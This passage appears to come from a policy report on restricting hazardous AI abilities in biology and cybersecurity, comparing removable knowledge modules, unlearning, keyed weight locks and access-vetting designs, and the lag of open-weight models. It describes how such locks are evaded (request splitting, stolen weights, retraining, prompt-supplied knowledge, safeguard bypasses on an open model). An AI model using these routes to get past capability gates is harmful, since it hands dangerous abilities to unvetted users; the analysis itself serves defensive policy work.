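The researchers first trained small models on children's stories, with subjects such as alien encounters as the restricted topics. They compared GRAM with separate models trained on filtered data and with unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after ordinary training. They then trained each model briefly on the restricted topics to see how much knowledge of them came back.

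| Method | General stories | Unlocked topics | Locked topics | Locked topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to matching filtering, while retraining almost completely reversed the unlearning. But 0.77 is far from zero, because a model learns from general stories most of what it needs to continue a story about aliens. Given an opening about a strange whirring noise, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when it had the alien module and about tiny robots without it.

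The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp programs. Lisp is a less common programming language, and it stood in for specialised code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens (pieces of words) of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again roughly matched filtering. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of abilities, whereas one GRAM model can supply all 16 combinations of its four modules. Turning on several modules at once did not reduce performance.

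LoRA, an alternative that trains small add-ons after the main model is finished, did about as well with one domain unlocked but generally got worse when several add-ons were on. No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, and GRAM had a bigger advantage when half the text had no label. Its ratio for locked domains was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

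Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, had found similar benefits when they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 350 steps of further training, the same as for a strictly filtered model, whereas a model treated with unlearning needed only 50. Their method needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

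Roland and colleagues also compared seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models lost more when a domain was missing, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. GRAM's result for unlocked virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the trend, which they attribute to a change in how they trained it.

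### What is unproven for leading models

Nobody has shown that this separation survives in a leading commercial model. Such models are much larger and undergo long additional training to follow instructions, use tools and reason. Roland and colleagues don't know whether that training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

The experiments also measured how well models predict text, not whether anyone could use them to design a virus or break into a server. The gap between the two may be large for cybersecurity, because the restricted data were academic papers on security, networks and operating systems, while ordinary code remained in the general data. A very good programmer can work out how to exploit a flaw without having read the papers, and a very good model may be able to as well. Vaccine research and dangerous virology overlap so much that it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

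A user can also restore missing knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone supplies the dangerous information in the prompt. A leading model that can search the internet might find the relevant papers itself. The retraining test covered only a limited attacker, with about half a million tokens of text per domain. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the ability, even in a filtered model.

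### A lock for models that anyone can download

Deleting the hazardous modules before publishing a model would also deny them to approved users. El Feghali and colleagues instead publish every parameter and lock some knowledge with a secret key that rearranges about 5% of the parameters. They taught 400 invented biographies to a 180-million-parameter model, which recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Guessing part of the key barely helped until more than 90% of it was correct.

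They offer no mathematical proof of security, and their largest model had 650 million parameters. That model's key would be about 13 kilobytes, so an approved user could easily pass it on. The developer could not then revoke the key or see how anyone used the model, whereas a hosted service can close an account.

### Which evasions each lock affects

The locks differ mainly in how they affect someone without approval.

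| Lock | Splitting a request | Stealing a copy of the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter around a capable model | Works if the filter passes each part | Gives the thief the ability without the filter |
| Variant trained to refuse less | Works if the public model accepts each part | Gives the thief the ability, and further training can weaken the refusals |
| Removable module | Gains little, unless the attacker supplies the missing knowledge | Gives the thief little, if the developer deleted the module from that copy |

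Removable modules could also limit substitution, because a developer could publish an open-weight model without adding to the supply of ungated hazardous abilities. The modules would not affect models that other companies have already released. An insider who can switch on modules or copy the complete model defeats this lock as easily as the others.

None of the three locks verifies a user's purpose. False purpose, borrowed identity and diversion all work through an approved account, and the developer unlocks the ability for that account whether or not its user is honest. But modules would let the developer unlock fewer abilities at a time. Someone who lied to get help with virology would get only the virology module, and would need a second approval for cybersecurity.

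## Comparing designs for AI against the evidence

However a developer restricts hazardous behaviours, someone has to decide who may unlock them. The decision could be based on a purpose typed into the prompt, an identity check with a signed declaration, professional credentials backed by an institution, permission for a particular target or task, work in a supervised environment, or a government licence for each case. Real programmes combine several of these methods, which have different weaknesses.

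### Why security and biology need different checks

The target of a security test has an owner, so the gatekeeper can check whether the owner agreed to the test. If a tester asks a model to attack a hospital's server, for example, the gatekeeper can phone the hospital. Some of the damage from a wrong approval is also reversible. Once the hospital repairs the flaw, the exploit stops working there, although the attacker keeps any records already copied.

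Unlike a security tester, a virologist has no system owner whom the developer can phone to confirm that the work is authorised. If a model explains to the wrong person how to make a virus spread more easily, the developer can close the account, but the person still knows how. Detecting misuse afterwards is therefore less useful in biology than in security.

Biological output is also harder to check than an exploit, which a security reviewer can run on a test machine to see what it does. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that no current system can reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. Comparing new proteins with known pathogens misses designs that resemble nothing in nature.

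Biology does have a second safeguard, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, usually from custom DNA. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the engineering biology consortium EBRC, describes DNA order screening as one of the last checkpoints before someone could build a hazard. The covert test with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus suggests that this screening often fails.

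### Six designs

The table leaves out substitution, which gets around all six designs.

| Design | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated in the prompt | Almost nothing | Every route | Refusals of honest users who explain themselves |
| Identity check and attestation | Repeated applications, crude borrowed identities | False purpose, rented or stolen identities, diversion, splitting | Privacy |
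| Credentials and a vouching institution | Borrowed identity, implausible purposes | Insider help, diversion, a false purpose that fits the job | Exclusion of independent and less established applicants |
| Authority over a target or task | False purpose and diversion against live systems | Research on widely used software, most of biology | A new approval for each job |
| Supervised environment with output checks | Diversion, and splitting if checkers compare requests | Facts that users memorise, harmful output that looks harmless | Staff, delay and less freedom to experiment |
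| Case-by-case government licence | Front companies that officials can identify | Diversion after approval | Long waits and few approved users |

The 2025 espionage campaign and the students' cyber defence competition both suggest that a purpose stated in the prompt is almost useless for telling users apart. It is still worth keeping, because a monitor can compare it with what the user does later.

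Wybitul puts the one-time price of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user. Together with an attestation, the check lets the developer link repeated applications and punish false statements, which matters to people with a job or licence to lose. However, it does not establish the user's purpose, and evading it may also be cheap. Dealers in the Worldcoin black market sold other people's eye scans for under $30. Honest users also lose some privacy, since the developer can connect a real person to every question. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports an interviewee's warning that some scientists may not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests will attract funding cuts or intimidation.

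Credentials are much harder to fake if the gatekeeper checks them with the issuer. One seller in GAO's test exposed a forged licence this way. A vouching institution adds somebody who knows the applicant and has a reputation to protect, although this did not stop Bryan Pesta, whose credentials were genuine. NIH knew of about one incident per 1,500 approvals, which suggests that most people admitted through vouching behave well, but it did not routinely audit them.

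Feldman and colleagues would give institutions a stronger incentive to be careful. If a university repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model, all its researchers could lose access. A company might hesitate to do this because it would punish many honest scientists. Feldman and colleagues also want companies to share lists of excluded users, so that those users can't simply move to another provider. Such lists contain only people who have already been caught, so Pesta would not yet have been on one when NIH approved his second dataset.

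Checking an applicant's authority over a target gives the gatekeeper better evidence than any description of the applicant's work, because the target's owner knows whether they ordered a test. But the gatekeeper has to ask the owner, and AI developers still rely heavily on the applicant's word. They could automate part of the check by having the applicant place a code on the server, as website owners do to prove they control a domain. This would suit live penetration tests but do little to control the search for flaws in software that thousands of organisations use, because an applicant can legitimately own one copy, and a flaw in that copy is usually present in the others.

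A supervised environment, such as the US Census Bureau's enclave, still helps when the check on purpose has failed, as long as someone checks the output, which nobody did at UK Biobank. In the strictest version for AI, the developer runs the model and gives the customer only the findings, such as the results of simulating a foreign state's attack. The customer then has to give the developer access to sensitive systems, which many companies would refuse to do.

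Rivera points out that researchers who can reach a model only through its developer's servers often can't fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or build other tools on top of it. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, without its code. Users could submit only ten jobs a day, and even the journal's reviewers could not see the code. A group of scientists complained that this prevented anyone from evaluating the model properly. Scientists had already spent time recreating the model's predecessor to get a version they could modify.

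Governments can draw on intelligence that developers lack and can delegate routine work. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, a laboratory registers, appoints a responsible official and controls daily access, while the Justice Department assesses the people seeking access. Feldman and colleagues suggest similar federal vetting for the riskiest biological models and acknowledge that it would be the hardest of their options to set up. Licences also become much less effective after approval. For example, hundreds of thousands of restricted chips reached China despite export licensing.

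### Where the published proposals disagree

The proposals for biology differ over who should do the checking. Feldman and colleagues assign this to the scientist's own institution, which confirms the scientist's identity, role and intended use. The company that hosts the model keeps a list of institutions it trusts, screens the model's output and watches for suspicious patterns over time. A human reviewer decides whether to suspend anyone.

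In one example, a scientist developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system flags them, and a reviewer sees that they fit the declared purpose and lets the work continue. If a user who claimed to be studying mitochondria generated the same sequences, the mismatch would trigger a closer review. Banks use a customer's stated purpose in the same way, and this design has the same weakness, because an attacker can declare vaccine research at the start.

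Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, leave the checking to each tool's developer or to a platform that hosts many tools. They sort tools into four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1, and anyone can download it. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new laboratory data on how variants behave, is at level 4.

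Their rules are stricter for downloading a model than for using it on the host's servers, where the host can monitor users. To download a level 4 model, a scientist needs a specific project, which the gatekeeper can verify from grant documents or by contacting a colleague who knows the plans. Hosted use requires a reason for access, a firmer identity check and evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. Carter and Butchello note that DNA suppliers often ask for more than this before filling a high-risk order, including a biosafety officer's signed approval. The 1918 influenza test suggests that practice is less consistent, at least for fragments that are legal to sell.

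Wybitul proposes a filter that sorts answers into categories by content. Users need the right credential for each category. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Feldman and colleagues distrust filters in biology, but their proposal conflicts with Wybitul's less than it seems to. Wybitul's filter only has to recognise that an answer concerns virology, which is much easier than predicting whether a new protein would be harmful.

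Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all queries. The burden would fall unevenly, since a working virologist might face the check in most conversations. But if the developer asks for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing, because they can decline to verify and accept the refusal they would have got anyway.

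Rivera argued in September 2025 that managed access was not appropriate for the biological design tools of the time. Nobody had clearly defined which abilities were dangerous, so developers could not know which tools to restrict or whom to trust. University groups build many of these tools and can't afford to run and maintain servers and vet users. However, Rivera expected that new tools might need tighter control in the near to medium term. The cost argument is strong for a university laboratory but hardly applies to OpenAI or Anthropic, which already host their models and check customers.

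Rivera wants funders to pay for shared hosting, as do Carter and Butchello. Rivera suggests the US Department of Energy's laboratories as hosts because they have powerful computers and experience with classified work. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that foreign scientists would trust a platform run by the US government. Carter and Butchello also see hosting as a way to widen access, because scientists without programming skills or expensive computers can use a hosted tool but may not be able to use a downloaded one.

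To reduce delays, Rivera recommends the "passport" that NIH's All of Us programme uses for health data. A researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility, and the researcher takes a course and passes a test. After that, the researcher describes each new project but doesn't have to apply again. This is much easier for honest scientists than a separate review of every project, but it would also have made access easier for Pesta.

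For security models, some researchers favour differential access: giving defenders stronger abilities than attackers can get. Developers would give priority to organisations whose work protects many others, such as makers of operating systems, and would select recipients more strictly as models become more capable. Project Glasswing roughly follows this approach. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are frequent targets but often lack the staff to use such a model, so they would have to rely on their suppliers to pass on the benefits.

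### Three applicants

Suppose three applicants want access: a penetration-testing firm with six employees, a university virologist, and an impostor with a registered company and a convincing website.

The testing firm gains little from explaining itself in a prompt or passing an identity check, because neither distinguishes it from a criminal. It can probably qualify on credentials, as it could for Anthropic's Red Team Access, although a new firm with equally skilled people would have to wait. Asking the target's owner to confirm the test suits the firm, since it already needs the client's permission. But the client may not want an AI company to know about the test, and each new job would require another confirmation. A supervised service could find flaws in the client's code without showing whether an attacker could get through the client's defences. Under government licensing, a firm this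 small would have had little chance of being among the roughly 20 customers approved for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

The virologist's best option is a vouching institution. The university already has a biosafety committee and keeps grant records, so the extra work is modest. A grant number could also tie access to a project, although each change in the research's direction would need a new approval. A supervised environment is useful for training a model on sensitive data, but less so for practical questions whose answers the virologist has to take back to the laboratory. A government licence might be tolerable for a few especially dangerous experiments, but one that excluded foreign nationals, as the June order did, could split the virologist's research group.

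A virologist in a country without a recognised biosafety certificate could do the same work as a certified virologist and still fail the credential check. Wybitul proposes manual approval for such people until regional authorities offer an alternative. Feldman and colleagues would let a recognised institution sponsor them and take responsibility for their conduct, but this favours scientists who already have contacts at such an institution.

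The impostor can type a plausible purpose and pass an identity check with a genuine passport, either their own or a hired director's. Requiring credentials makes the scheme slower and more expensive, particularly if the gatekeeper phones the clients named in the application. A patient criminal group could still hire certified testers who don't know what their employer intends. If the impostor wants to attack a hospital's live server, asking the hospital whether it approved the work should be enough to block the request. A supervised service would give the impostor only a list of flaws, so they would have to write the attack elsewhere. An official's visit might also stop a company with no real premises, as it did in some of GAO's tests.

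An impostor who claims to run a biotechnology start-up is harder to catch, because there is no client or owner to ask. The gatekeeper can look for a laboratory, a biosafety committee and a funder who knows the project, but Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to satisfy these checks. Credentials combined with the owner's confirmation would stop most impostors in security work without excluding small firms. In biology, a capable impostor would still have a reasonable chance of getting past even a careful combination of vouching, project approval and monitoring, which is a reason to unlock less in that field.

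### How far behind the ungated models are

All of these checks are limited because people can use open-weight models instead, and those are usually only a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in the spring that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

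In cybersecurity, the gap between leading open-weight and closed models was four to seven months when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 in long simulated attacks on a company's network. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's security skills to be similar to those of February's Opus 4.6 and well short of those of the strongest closed US models.

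Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that it matches the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its release, that would be before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But an average score can hide a dangerous skill. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outside experiments with GLM-5.3 support their assessment of its skill.

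The substitute can also be cheaper. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an equivalent run with GLM-5.2 would cost an estimated $46. Once people have downloaded a model like GLM-5.2, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its users.

AISI cautions against applying its figures to other abilities, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models in the comparison. An applicant rejected by a US company may therefore get a less expert answer elsewhere, with fewer obstacles.

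### Whether a few months help

Supporters of restricted release argue that defenders can use the delay. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with helping trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. That is a substantial benefit, but users remain exposed to each flaw until the software's maker repairs it and they install the repair.

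A repair can also reveal the flaw it fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A head start therefore helps most when companies can deliver repairs quickly.

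Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, is fairly hopeful about the many serious flaws disclosed in October. Lambert saw the strain on security teams as a sign that people were doing the repairs, but expected the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right about different defenders, since a large software company can repair its products far faster than a hospital can update its equipment.

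Time spent on approval reduces the time defenders have before attackers get an equivalent model. If an open-weight model catches up in four to seven months, a two-day decision leaves a defender nearly all of that time. A licence that took six to nine months, as access to confidential US census records does, could arrive after attackers had downloaded something equivalent. Small initial releases have a similar effect. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*), so other defenders had to wait.

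Governments could try to lengthen the gap. Feldman and colleagues suggest restricting exports of the most capable biological models, or making research funding conditional on keeping them on controlled servers. Neither measure would bind a Chinese developer such as Z.ai. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed models reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

Nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a virus in a few months, so a delay is less useful in biology unless others use the time to strengthen the later safeguard. Rivera wants DNA suppliers to keep updating their screening to catch AI-designed sequences that resemble no known pathogen. Better screening would protect against designs from any model, including models that anyone can download.
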